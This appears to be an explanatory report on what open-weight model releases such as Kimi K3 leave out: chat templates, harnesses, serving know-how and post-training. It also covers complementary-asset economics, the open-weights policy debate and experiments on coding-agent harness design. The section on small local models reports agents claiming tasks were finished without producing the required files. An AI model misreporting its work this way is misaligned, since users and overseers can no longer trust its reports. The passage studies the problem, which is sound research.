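# What open model weights leave out: harnesses, tooling and deployment know-how

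## From a weights file to a working system

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone may download and run it. Engineers call these numbers parameters or weights, and a saved file of them a checkpoint. In a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, the weights determine how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. The largest models have trillions of weights.

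A programmer might download Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, to fix a bug in her software project. First, she or a company she pays has to load the weights onto specialised chips. Software then has to put her request into the exact format used in the model's training. Another program, the harness, has to give the model her code, carry out the edits and commands it proposes, and determine when to stop. The download includes some of what she needs, but Moonshot has not released the rest.

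### What the download contains

A copy of Moonshot AI's release on Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open models, contains 118 files totalling 1.56 terabytes. Almost all of the data is weights, split into 96 files. The other 22 files include a configuration file that gives the model's dimensions, a few Python scripts, documentation and a licence.

A few of these small files matter a great deal. Language models read and write tokens, which are numbered words or fragments of words. The tokenizer converts text into tokens and back. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. K3's is about a million, according to *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's model card (the documentation page released with a model). Her instructions, the relevant code and the record of everything tried so far must all fit in this window.

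A less obvious component is the chat template. A language model only continues a text, so software uses the template to write a whole conversation out as one long string, with markers where each message begins and ends and a description of any tools the model may use. Most software looks for the template in a standard format, but K3 shipped without one. A volunteer pointed out on Moonshot AI's discussion page for the model that K3's conversation format exists only as a Python script, so programs that do not run the script get no template. Within hours of the release, Unsloth, a company that repackages open models, published a substitute, but the volunteer found that it departed from the original in every conversation that declared tools, as an agent's conversations normally do. The volunteer wrote a replacement that matched the original on all 24,000 randomly generated test conversations.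 A second user then found that this replacement failed in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on modest hardware, when a tool's result followed a tool call, because of a clash over one variable's name. Nobody in the exchange measured how an inexact template affects the number of tasks solved, so its practical importance is unknown.

Like K3, the V4 models from DeepSeek, another Chinese laboratory, came without a standard template. DeepSeek instead provided a folder of scripts and test cases. Unsloth again supplied a template and, according to its *DeepSeek V4 Flash GGUF*, tested it on more than 4,000 conversations.

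Tokenizers can cause similar problems. A contributor offered K3 users a tokenizer in a more widely supported format, and a tester reported on Moonshot AI's discussion page that it split 1,016 sample strings exactly as the original did. But chat formatting stopped working with the new tokenizer, which also converted the literal text of an end-of-message marker into the marker itself. A line containing that text in one of the programmer's files could therefore be read as the end of her message.

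The licence sets out what she may do with all this. Moonshot AI lets anyone use, modify and sell K3 free of charge, with conditions that apply only to large companies. A business that sells access to the model must first reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Purely internal use is exempt from both requirements. DeepSeek released V4 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence without such thresholds.

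*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights and tokenizer, a full account of the architecture, and enough code to compute the model's output probabilities for any input. This standard is useful for researchers, but a release can meet it and still give a programmer trying to fix a bug only a list of probabilities for the next token.

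### Running the weights or renting them

Inference means getting output from a trained model. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Serving means running inference for many users at an acceptable speed and cost. Free programs called serving engines are built for this.

Free weights can still take work to run. One user described on Moonshot AI's discussion page how they got K3 to run on sixteen Nvidia H200 chips in two machines. Most official instructions assumed a newer generation of chips. The first serving engine, a special version of vLLM, loaded far more data onto each chip than it should have. Doubling the number of chips barely helped, which suggested that the engine was copying some large component to every chip instead of dividing it among them. Another engine, SGLang, loaded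 the same files correctly, but the user still had to make two repairs that the official recipe did not mention. They had to tell each machine which network connection to use and move a temporary folder off the shared disk, where sixteen processes were overwriting one another's files and crashing. After that, the system took thirteen minutes to start and produced about 17 tokens a second for a single request.

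This is one person's experience on one kind of hardware, and a later version of vLLM may well have fixed the first problem. Still, it is an example of the kind of knowledge that the weights leave out. The user posted the working scripts for anyone to copy, which is one way such knowledge can spread.

The programmer can avoid nearly all of this by renting. Hosting companies load open weights onto their own chips and sell access over the internet, usually at a price per token. She then needs no chips of her own and no staff to look after them. K3's weights alone are too large for any single chip. But she relies on the host to get the template, the tokenizer and the engine right, her code leaves her premises, and she can retrain the model only if the host offers that service. Unlike a customer of a closed model, she can switch to another host that offers the same weights. The K3 licence limits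 her choice somewhat, because larger hosts need Moonshot's agreement to offer the model.

### The agent loop

Once the model responds to requests, whether it runs on local machines or a host's, the harness can start work. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) define a language-model agent as a model paired with a harness. In their account, the model reasons and proposes actions, while the harness determines what the model sees, which actions it can take, where to store its progress and how to check the result.

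For the bug, the loop runs roughly as follows. The harness sends the model the programmer's request, general instructions and a list of tools, such as ones for reading a file or running a command. The model replies with a proposed action, perhaps running the project's tests. The harness runs them, then adds the output, including the error message, to the text and sends it all back. The model's next replies propose reading the file that the error points to, then making an edit, then running the tests again. The loop ends when a reply marks the work as finished or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

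The model keeps no memory between these calls, so each call has to include a record of the earlier ones. Moonshot trained K3 on histories that include its past reasoning, and according to the model card, a harness must return each earlier message complete, with the reasoning and tool calls as well as the visible answer. If a harness discarded the reasoning to save space, K3 would receive a kind of record it was not trained on.

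Moonshot's harness, Kimi Code CLI, is not in the K3 download, but it is free. The company published it under the MIT licence in June 2026, as The Context's *Kimi Code CLI Goes Open Source* (2026) reported, and users can configure it to run other companies' models too. Moonshot recommends it on the K3 card as the harness the model "works best with", and used it for six of the nine coding benchmarks listed there. An agent's benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness, so a programmer who runs K3 in another harness may not get the published scores.

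### What the developer keeps

The larger omissions concern how the weights were made. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (no relation to Moonshot, despite the similar name), gives an unusually full account of this. Training takes an untrained model and repeatedly adjusts its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token in a huge body of text. The university's largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in this first stage, called pre-training, and then on about 1.9 trillion more tokens of carefully chosen material.

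Post-training then turns a text predictor into a model that can do a job. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the outcomes, and the training process adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The K2-Horizon team trained separate versions of its largest model in this way for five kinds of work, including search and tool use, then merged them into one. Tests showed that the merged model still had weaknesses, including poor performance with unfamiliar harness formats, so the team trained it further on demonstrations. Weights can therefore reflect the particular harnesses used in training.

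Post-training can continue after a release and change a model considerably. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November 2026, is K3 with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields of work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a rise from 55.95% to 61.2% on the company's test of long coding tasks. To achieve this, Moonshot's engineers reworked the training software, the isolated environments in which the model practises, and the system for checking the quality of those environments. The test is internal, so outsiders can use the improved weights but cannot repeat the measurement.

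Few developers disclose this part of the work. For K3, NVIDIA's documentation lists the size, collection and labelling of the training data as undisclosed. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that Moonshot published some of its training infrastructure but none of the datasets. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argue in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that "open source" often overstates how much developers share, because nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without its training data and code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, with many arrangements in between. K3 is one of these.

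Fully open models come with the most material. For K2-Horizon the university released 380 checkpoints from all stages of training, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and 17 repositories of code, including its reinforcement-learning and testing software. Where it did not publish the data for the later stages, it published the programs that generate that data. The Swiss project behind *Apertus 1.5* (2026) likewise offers its weights, training code and evaluation code under a permissive licence and uses only public datasets. Few people could afford to repeat a training run of 15 trillion tokens, but a university group or a small company can study these recipes and reuse the cheaper, later parts, which a K3 user has to work out largely alone.

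### Seven layers and two questions

Between the weights and the repaired program, then, lie several layers of software, skill and data:

- The harness, which gives the model instructions and tools, manages its context and decides when to stop.
- Elicitation and testing. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the best performance it is capable of, by finding the right instructions, settings and tools. DeepSeek, for instance, advises a context window of at least 384,000 tokens for V4's most thorough reasoning mode, a detail that a newcomer would be unlikely to guess.
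- Post-training, by which a holder can adapt the weights to a particular field or harness.
- Serving.
- Chip software, which translates a model's calculations into instructions for a particular make of chip. Developers built most AI code on CUDA, Nvidia's software, and other chips need their own versions. Huawei has announced support for K3.1 Pro on its Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).
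- Engineers' skill, some of it tacit, which means that people have it without having written it down.
- Usage data, the records of how people use a deployed system and respond to it. These go to whoever runs the service. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps in October, before it released the weights.

Harnesses, tooling and deployment know-how are what economists call complementary assets, things an inventor or user needs in addition to the invention itself. How much they matter here depends on how much capability lies in them rather than in the weights, and on which of them a less resourced holder can get for free. A less resourced holder is someone who has the weights but far less money, computing power and staff than a leading laboratory.

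People often defend open weights as a check on the concentration of power in a few companies, and the best open weights are now close to the leading closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the most capable ones an average of four months behind in the first part of 2026, and six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities as of October. Those figures are based on test scores, and getting the scores requires someone who can run the model and test it properly. The programmer with her download is about as far behind as the scores imply if the missing layers add little or have good free versions. If they add a lot and only large companies have them, she is more than four months behind, and renting from a host would narrow the gap only by supplying the serving and the chip software.

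## Theory: who gains when weights are free to copy

The economist David Teece gave the classic account of complementary assets in a 1986 paper, where he wanted to explain why inventors so often earn less from their inventions than the companies that copy them. In 1999 the journal *Research Policy* noted that the paper was its most cited ever, according to Teece's *Publications* page.

His main example is the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the paper, he describes how the British company EMI developed the scanner and introduced it in the United States in 1973. The machine was far more complex than the equipment hospitals were used to, so hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI could not provide. Rivals could also take a scanner apart and copy its main features. Two of them, General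 Electric and Technicare, already had experience selling medical equipment and a reputation for good service. Technicare overtook EMI by 1978, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. In 1979 EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the scanner, and that year the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI into a takeover.

### Why the profit moves

Teece calls the regime around an invention "tight" if the inventor can stop others from copying it and "loose" if not. His example of a tight regime is the formula for Coca-Cola. His example of a loose one is the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best plan under constraints, which anyone can use after reading about it.

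An inventor in a tight regime has time to build or buy whatever else the product needs. In a loose regime, rivals soon offer the same thing and compete its price down. Customers still need manufacturing, distribution and repair, so the profit goes to the firms that control the scarcest of these. Teece argues that firms with a complete monopoly over such assets could take all the profit.

A lot depends on how closely an asset is tied to the invention:

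- Generic assets work for many products. A factory that makes running shoes uses mostly ordinary equipment, apart from the moulds for the soles.
- Specialised assets involve dependence in one direction. Container shipping needed trucks more than truckers needed containers, because a truck could cheaply switch to a flatbed.
- Cospecialised assets depend on each other. Mazda's rotary engine needed special repair shops, and the shops needed Mazda's engine.

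An inventor can usually hire generic assets. The other kinds are harder to get by contract because someone has to make an investment that loses its value if the partnership fails. Canon supplied copier parts for Apple's LaserWriter printer only after Apple had promised to pay for a certain number.

Publishing a model's weights creates about the loosest regime possible, since a rival can copy the product without taking it apart. In Teece's story, the copiers who beat EMI were established companies that already had what EMI lacked. A small workshop that copied the scanner would have had no service network either. A less resourced holder who downloads the weights can copy the product, as those companies did, but is otherwise more like the workshop. Free copying therefore gives the most help to firms that hold the complementary assets, and these firms are often already large.

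Teece was writing about profit, however, and the programmer who downloaded K3 only wants her bug fixed. If several suppliers compete to provide what she is missing, she can buy it at a modest price and leave the profit to them. The theory is bad news for her only where a missing asset has few suppliers, or none willing to sell.

### The application to AI

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj apply Teece's framework to generative AI in *Old Moats for New Models* (2024). They doubt that patents or secrecy can keep competitors out for long, but they expect a few large companies to dominate development of the most capable models because those companies control the complementary assets. Newcomers would mostly build applications on top of those models, as app developers do on smartphones.

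The paper lists six such assets: computing infrastructure, serving, safety and governance procedures, benchmarks, non-public training data and "data network effects". These effects arise when use of a model generates information that improves it, which attracts more users. Compute is also a scarce complement, but a holder of the weights can rent it with enough money, whereas know-how and private data are often not for sale.

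The paper also distinguishes the science behind the models, which universities teach widely, from the practical skill of training them well, which includes an intuition for which settings to try and how to handle irregular data. Azoulay and colleagues compare this skill to recombinant DNA research, which for many years spread mainly through long apprenticeships with the pioneers, although its scientific basis seemed open to all. Someone who downloads published weights gets a trained model but learns little about how to train one.

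There are historical examples on both sides. The patents on synthetic insulin formulations expired more than two decades ago, yet Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market. But an academic laboratory produced RoseTTAFold, which predicts protein shapes, soon after Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. The training data were mostly public, and the users were experts who needed little help to run it. So missing complements may matter less where users are skilled and data are open.

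The paper's best evidence against its own forecast is the leak of Llama, a language model from Meta. In March 2023, a week after Meta began taking requests for access, someone posted the weights online. Within a month, outsiders had trained versions to follow instructions and compressed others to run on ordinary devices. They relied partly on techniques that need little compute, such as LoRA, which adapts a large model without retraining all of it. By the end of the year, 30% of the language models that start-ups and academic groups introduced were built on Llama or its direct descendants. The leak shows that many people could do useful post-training once they had the weights, but not how well the results worked. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the benchmarks of the time were too weak to support claims of parity. Many people still chose closed models after the leak.

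They also describe a way out of the concentrated market they expect, in which a "rogue" technology giant might release its models for its own strategic reasons. They had Meta in mind and compared the result to Android, Google's nominally open phone software. Android let many companies make phones but did not lead to many rival operating systems. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have since taken over much of this role. The paper's warning that a sponsor can change its terms applies to them too, and Moonshot's licence for K3 already requires large hosting companies to negotiate.

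David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West reached a similar conclusion in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024). They separated AI into models, data, labour (including the people who label data and rate models' answers), software frameworks and computing power, and asked what openness provides in each. In their view, the most open systems let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend existing models, but openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in the industry. Even free software can benefit its sponsor, because what outsiders build with a framework that Meta or Google created fits easily into that company's own systems. In an earlier version of the argument, which Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, they described AI's essential resources as "pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies".

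Both papers are mainly about who can make leading models. This matters less to someone who only wants to run one, because the published weights already reflect the labelled data and the human ratings. The programmer benefits from both without paying for them. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, likewise says that people with open weights can use a model but cannot improve on it the way a leading laboratory can. But models age quickly. Moonshot, for example, released K3 in July 2026 and published the weights of the further-trained K3.1 Pro in November. A holder who cannot make such improvements has to wait for someone else to release them.

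### Open weights as a check on power

The political argument for open weights is that they should make it harder for a small group to dominate everyone else. If only a few people controlled the most capable AI, they could use it to do so. But if many independent people and institutions had comparable AI, they could notice what such a group was doing, defend themselves and compete with it. Publishing the weights gives everyone the same model, and the developer cannot take it back.

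People have made this argument for years. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website of the AI education group fast.ai, warns that if only groups rich enough to train the best models, or unscrupulous enough to steal them, can use them, those groups "could become more powerful than any state". Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, worries that a company that controls access to the frontier may come to see itself as the frontier's governor, and adds that "good intentions are not a governance system". CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, says more cautiously that open models may make excessive concentration in the AI industry less likely or less extensive.

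*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, considers future AI that can surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, hacking and political strategy. It identifies exclusive access to such AI as one of three main risk factors for a coup. If everyone had these capabilities, it argues, a small group would struggle to seize a country because "different actors could keep each other in check". It therefore recommends sharing access.

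This does not justify open weights in general, though. Forethought would share strategic abilities with the public where possible, but give hacking abilities first to people who protect critical systems and keep military ones under the oversight of several government bodies. Open release does not allow such distinctions. It also leaves out whatever a company uses internally before release, and the best open models trail the best closed ones by some months.

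According to the objection from missing complements, people who have the same model may not be equally able to use it. Suppose a large company and a small hospital both download a model that is good at finding security flaws. The company has a harness that can search thousands of programs, staff who know how to direct it, and records of which approaches worked before. The hospital has two IT technicians, so it is far less able to attack or defend with the same weights. Forethought notes that access can remain effectively exclusive if everyone has the model but only a few have enough computing power to get the best out of it. The same reasoning applies to harnesses, skill and data.

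Missing complements, such as tooling and deployment know-how, are a much more serious problem for the claim that open weights give every person independence than for the claim that they keep a few companies in check. The first claim requires individuals to be able to use the weights well, while for the second it may be enough if several dozen universities, public agencies and mid-sized firms can.

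### The industry letter and the reply

The fullest recent statement of the case for open weights is Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, which more than a hundred companies had signed by August. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3 set off the campaign, and Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. The letter argues that competition "keeps the gains of AI broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands", and that open weights create competition in chips, applications and services as well as among model developers. It also says that open weights let organisations control their own data and avoid depending on one provider. On security, it says that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

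Many signatories sell complements to open models. Nvidia and AMD sell chips, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computing power, and LangChain sells tools for building agents. On Teece's account, free weights should increase demand for all of these. That gives the companies a motive to support open models, but it does not make their argument wrong. OpenAI and Google, whose main products are closed models, also signed. In the letter, the signatories also ask policymakers for wider access to compute and investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, which implies that weights alone are not enough.

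Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered in a company statement that he had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good that costs nothing "besides the compute needed to run them". The weights are free to download, but this description leaves out the cost of the harness, testing and staff.

Defenders of open weights can reasonably reply that many of the missing complements are software, which is as easy to copy as weights. General Electric's service network could not be copied this way, and every repair shop for Mazda's engine cost money to equip, but a harness needs to be written only once. Moonshot gives away its harness, volunteers had a working substitute for K3's missing chat template soon after release, and some of the letter's signatories, such as Ollama and OpenCode, publish free programs for running models or building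 agents. A strong coding model can also help its holder write whatever is still missing.

The reply is weaker where the complement is not code, or where its owner has no reason to publish it. Free programs also take skill to run, as the user who struggled to get K3 working on sixteen chips found. Copying takes time too. If a good free tool arrives three months after a model and a better model arrives a month later, the holder of the weights has had only a month to use the first model with the tool.

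### Three questions for each layer

The dispute depends on how scarce each layer is, how hard it is to copy, and how specific it is to one model. A layer is scarce if few people can supply it, hard to copy if even someone who has seen it work would struggle to reproduce it, and specific if a version made for another model is a poor substitute.

A layer that is scarce, hard to copy and tied to one model can leave the advantage with its owner even when the weights are free. A layer that is easy to copy should get cheap quickly, whoever invents it. If a layer is scarce and hard to copy but works with any model, a holder of the weights can hire or rent it, and the obstacle is money. The table gives the answers that the theory and the K3 release suggest, before any measurements.

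| Layer | Scarce? | Hard to copy? | Specific to one model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | No, good free ones exist | No, if the owner publishes the code | Partly, because developers train models with particular harnesses |
| Elicitation and testing | Yes, few people do it well | The skill is; written-down settings are not | Largely |
| Post-training | Partly; practice tasks and compute cost money | Partly; some developers publish recipes | Yes, the result is a new version of one model |
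| Serving | Less so where hosts compete | The engines are free, but running them well takes practice | Partly; new models often need changes to the engine |
| Chip software | Yes, outside Nvidia's chips | Yes, rebuilding it is slow | Mostly no; it is specific to the chip |
| Engineers' skill | Yes | Yes, where it is tacit | Mostly no |
| Usage data | Yes, it goes to whoever runs the service | Yes, while the owner keeps it private | Partly |

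The harness is the hardest layer to classify. Its code is easy to copy, but a developer that trains a model and builds a harness together can make each depend on the other, as Mazda's engine and its repair shops did. K3's case looks more like container shipping, because Moonshot's harness also runs other companies' models and so depends less on K3 than K3 may depend on it. If K3 performs almost as well in other harnesses, the programmer can use any free one. If it performs much worse, she needs Moonshot's, which is also free. She would be worse off against a closed laboratory whose private model and harness work unusually well together, because she could download neither.

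## Component experiments: what each part of a harness does

How well K3 works in a free harness depends on which jobs the harness does for it and how well it would perform without that help. Many harnesses are open source, so researchers can read how the parts work, change only one of them and rerun the same tasks.

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding harnesses on 12 points of design. The sample includes OpenCode, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, but not Claude Code, because Anthropic does not publish its source. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a similar study of eleven systems, includes Claude Code, using a circulated snapshot of its source.

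### One bug, part by part

When the programmer asks the harness to fix a failing test, the harness sends the model her request along with general instructions, called the system prompt, that set out the agent's role, its limits and the format of its replies. It also sends a list of tools. Each tool's definition names an action the model may request, describes what the action does and lists the details the model must supply. Rombaut counted between 0 and 37 tools per harness, but every harness that lets the model choose its own steps provides a way to read files, search them, edit them and run commands. The deliberately minimal mini-swe-agent does all this with one tool, which runs commands in bash, a standard command line.

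Next the model has to find the faulty code. In eight of the 13 harnesses it requests keyword searches and reads the results. Others prepare a map of the project. Aider uses PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, to rank files by how much the rest of the code refers to them, and the user picks the files to work on. AutoCodeRover can use the tests to list suspect functions, which are those that failing tests run often and passing tests run rarely.

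A model produces only text, so the harness needs a rule for turning a reply into a change to a file. Five of the 13 harnesses use exact replacement, where the reply quotes a passage from the file and gives the new version. Rombaut notes that separate teams arrived at this format, apparently because models handle it more reliably than line numbers. Aider supports 13 edit formats and selects one to suit the model.

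A model's edit may contain a mistake, such as a misspelt variable name. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness that runs a quick checker on every edited Python file and adds any syntax errors or undefined names to the tool's result, so the model can correct them before using a step to run the tests.

After a few dozen steps, the history may no longer fit in the context window. Rombaut found seven ways that harnesses handle this, including cutting off the oldest messages, dropping old tool results, and having a model write a summary.

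If the tests still fail, Aider sends the failures back to the model, up to a fixed number of times. Agentless instead generates 20 independent fixes by default and chooses one by majority vote. Moatless Tools explores a tree of partial attempts, scores them and returns to the promising ones. A harness also has to stop runs that aren't making progress. Fan and colleagues' harness allows 300 steps, inserts a reminder after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failing ones.

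Rombaut's comparison did not measure performance, but it shows that designers agree on the basic tools and edit formats and disagree most about how to shorten the history. The experiments also give their clearest results on that question.

### Fitting the history into the window

In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) ran the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The tasks are real problems from GitHub, and one counts as solved if the project's tests pass. The context window held 20,480 tokens, about a fiftieth of K3's.

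In the control runs, the harness kept the whole history and stopped when it no longer fit in the context window. In the other runs, the harness began shortening old tool results once the prompt filled half the window. It kept the four newest results whole and only the beginning and end of older ones, keeping less of a result the older it was. It also warned the model when it kept repeating a failing command, and caught a few predictable command mistakes. The number of complete solutions rose from 43 to 72. With the same settings, it rose from 22 to 53, from 16 to 25 and from 32 to 54 for three other open models.

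Careful shortening helped less as the window grew. It raised the score from 76 to 87 at 43,008 tokens but made no real difference at 262,144 tokens, where the score went from 102 to 101. A larger window helped the plain harness more than careful shortening did, but it needs more memory, which a holder with fewer resources may not have.

Lewis ran each task once per version, so the study does not measure how much results vary by chance. Chance is still unlikely to explain the improvement at the smallest window, where 34 tasks succeeded only with the changes and 5 only without them. Lewis tested the changes together, so the warnings' contribution is unknown. The control was also weak because it halted when the window was full, which ended many tasks it might have finished. The improved version made about twice as many calls to the model as the control.

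Fan and colleagues tested shortening the history separately from other changes. They used three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 model, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and Mistral-Medium-3.5, with 128 billion. On all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, shortening the history added an average of 35.7 points with a window of 32,000 tokens, 15.9 with 64,000, 5.5 with 96,000 and 2.7 with 128,000. Without it, 78.7% of runs with the 32,000-token window ended because the history overflowed.

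The four context-management methods tested solved similar numbers of tasks. The cheapest overall replaced bulky old results with short placeholders and asked the model for a summary only if the history was still too long. The model almost never used a more elaborate feature that let it retrieve the removed text. So the valuable part of context management is a simple rule that anyone can copy from the published descriptions.

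### Ready-made tools or a command line

Fan and colleagues also removed the tools for reading, searching and editing files, leaving the model with only bash. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with the full set of tools and with bash alone.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
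|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3, 30 billion | 25.2 → 10.2 | 13.5 → 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3, 120 billion | 44.0 → 42.4 | 28.1 → 23.6 |
| Nemotron-3, 550 billion | 65.8 → 69.4 | 44.9 → 50.6 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5, 128 billion | 68.6 → 45.4 | 37.1 → 43.8 |

The largest Nemotron did at least as well with bash alone as with more tools, and its cost per task fell by 53% on SWE-bench Verified and 30% on Terminal-Bench because it could combine several operations in one command. The smallest model kept requesting tools from its training that the harness no longer offered. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its bash-only runs ended after such a request.

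Mistral's results suggest that some capable models need more than a command line. With the full set of tools, its model matched the largest Nemotron on SWE-bench Verified. With only bash, it scored 23 points lower, and a third of its runs ended before it had edited any file. On Terminal-Bench it already did most of its work through bash, and removing the other tools seemed to help, although with 89 tasks the gain could be chance. What a model practised in training may therefore matter as much as its general ability. The bash-only version also lost the automatic check after each edit, so the comparison changed more than the list of tools.

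Planning also affected weak and strong models differently. With planning on, the harness had the model write a to-do list and showed it the list again at every step. The smallest Nemotron solved 25.2% of the SWE-bench tasks with the list and 13.6% without it. Without the list, 68.6% of its runs ended before it made any edit. For the largest Nemotron and Mistral's model, the list cut costs by about 30% on the same tasks but lowered the success rate by 2.0 and 0.4 points. Most of the steps they saved were checks of finished edits.

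### Thirty-five releases of one harness

Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) studied five open-source harness projects in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, and four of them put out between 10 and 18 releases a week. If each release improved the agent a little, someone using open weights with an older or home-made harness would soon fall behind.

The team tested this by running 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, the harness for Alibaba's Qwen models, with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B. Each release attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice. The releases solved 30.5% of tasks on average, with no significant trend from older to newer versions. One of the earliest releases had the best score, 39%. The average number of tokens used per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones.

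The extra cost seems to come from longer prompts and more frequent model calls. Growth in the system prompt and tool definitions made the opening text about 8% longer, and the newer releases called the model 18% more often. These effects multiply because a harness sends the whole history with every call. One release used 52% more tokens than its predecessor from the day before and solved the same share of tasks. Every change that the researchers linked to a decline had passed the project's automated tests, which check whether the code runs, not how well the agent works.

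Fifty tasks are too few to judge any single release. With two runs each, a score of about 30% has a margin of error of several points, so some of the differences between releases are probably noise. The flat trend over all 35 releases is more convincing, but it applies to one fixed model and one kind of task. Developers may have been adapting the harness to newer models, or adding safeguards and features that don't improve scores on bug-fixing tests. For someone with a fixed set of weights, it makes sense to keep a harness version that works, because automatic updates can raise the bill without solving more bugs.

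### Skill files

Harness designers can also pass on expertise through skill files, which are written instructions, sometimes with scripts and templates, that a harness loads into the context for a particular kind of work. One popular website listed more than 1.55 million skill files in September 2026. If they work, they turn some of the know-how that weights leave out into text that anyone can copy.

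*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks in eight fields, with and without skill files chosen for the task, using 18 combinations of model and harness. With the skill files, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science and 11.6 in software engineering.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, found almost no benefit from skill files. They generated ten tasks from each of 98 public skill files for software work and ran every task with and without the file in four combinations of model and harness. The share of checks passed rose from 76.6% without the files to 76.9% with them. Four files helped significantly, two did harm and 92 made no detectable difference. Even the six are uncertain, because 98 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about five such results by chance.

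Much of the conflict comes from how the teams chose their material. The *SkillsBench* maintainers rejected tasks on which the files made no measurable difference, which raises the average gain. Some of their tasks also come from specialised fields that a model's training may cover thinly. Han and colleagues tested files from a public marketplace on ordinary programming tasks, which the agents already did fairly well. Their most useful file improved results by 17.7 points by instructing the agent to use the expected software library. Without the file, the agent wrote its own code instead in half the runs. The most harmful file lowered results by 17.0 points, partly because the agent followed its templates and put work in the wrong place, against the task's explicit instructions.

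A skill file therefore seems most useful when it tells the model to do something it would not otherwise do, and its author knows the work. A hospital's own coding rules might qualify, while general advice on good programming probably would not. The agents could not supply this knowledge for themselves. When Li and colleagues had three of them write their own skill files before starting, they scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no files. Some of the files contained confident mistakes, and the agents never opened others.

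### Harnesses for small local models

Small models can run on a single consumer graphics card, which makes them attractive to people with little money. According to *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026), these models typically fail by stopping with files missing, repeating one action until the budget runs out, or reporting success without checking.

Mingbird is a free harness that the two researchers wrote for models of one to nine billion parameters. When the model marks a task as finished, the harness checks the working folder and sends the model back to work if the required files are missing or wrong. On 18 tasks with each of four models, Mingbird averaged 0.886 on a scale from 0 to 1, while three other free harnesses averaged 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405. In a test on 18 new tasks, switching off five of the six completion checks lowered the score by 0.152.

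A follow-up study complicated that explanation. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) compared five harnesses on four models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. Mingbird had the highest average at every size, but this time switching off all six checks had no effect distinguishable from chance. A simpler rule that blocks repeated actions mattered more. Removing it from the smallest model's runs lowered the score by 0.411 and left eight of the 18 tasks with no file.

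The main difficulty was getting any output. Of 357 usable runs, 127 left none of the required files, and 85 of those ended normally, as if the work were complete. The share of runs that left no required files ranged from 6% with Mingbird to 69% with mini-swe-agent, which gives the model only bash. That fits how the smallest Nemotron's performance collapsed without its ready-made tools.

Wang and Huang tested their own product on their own tasks, so the comparison deserves some caution. They planned four comparisons in advance, all against the harness goose, and only two remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. But their finding that the headline feature does not explain the product's lead is more credible because it counts against their own design.

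### Harnesses written by AI

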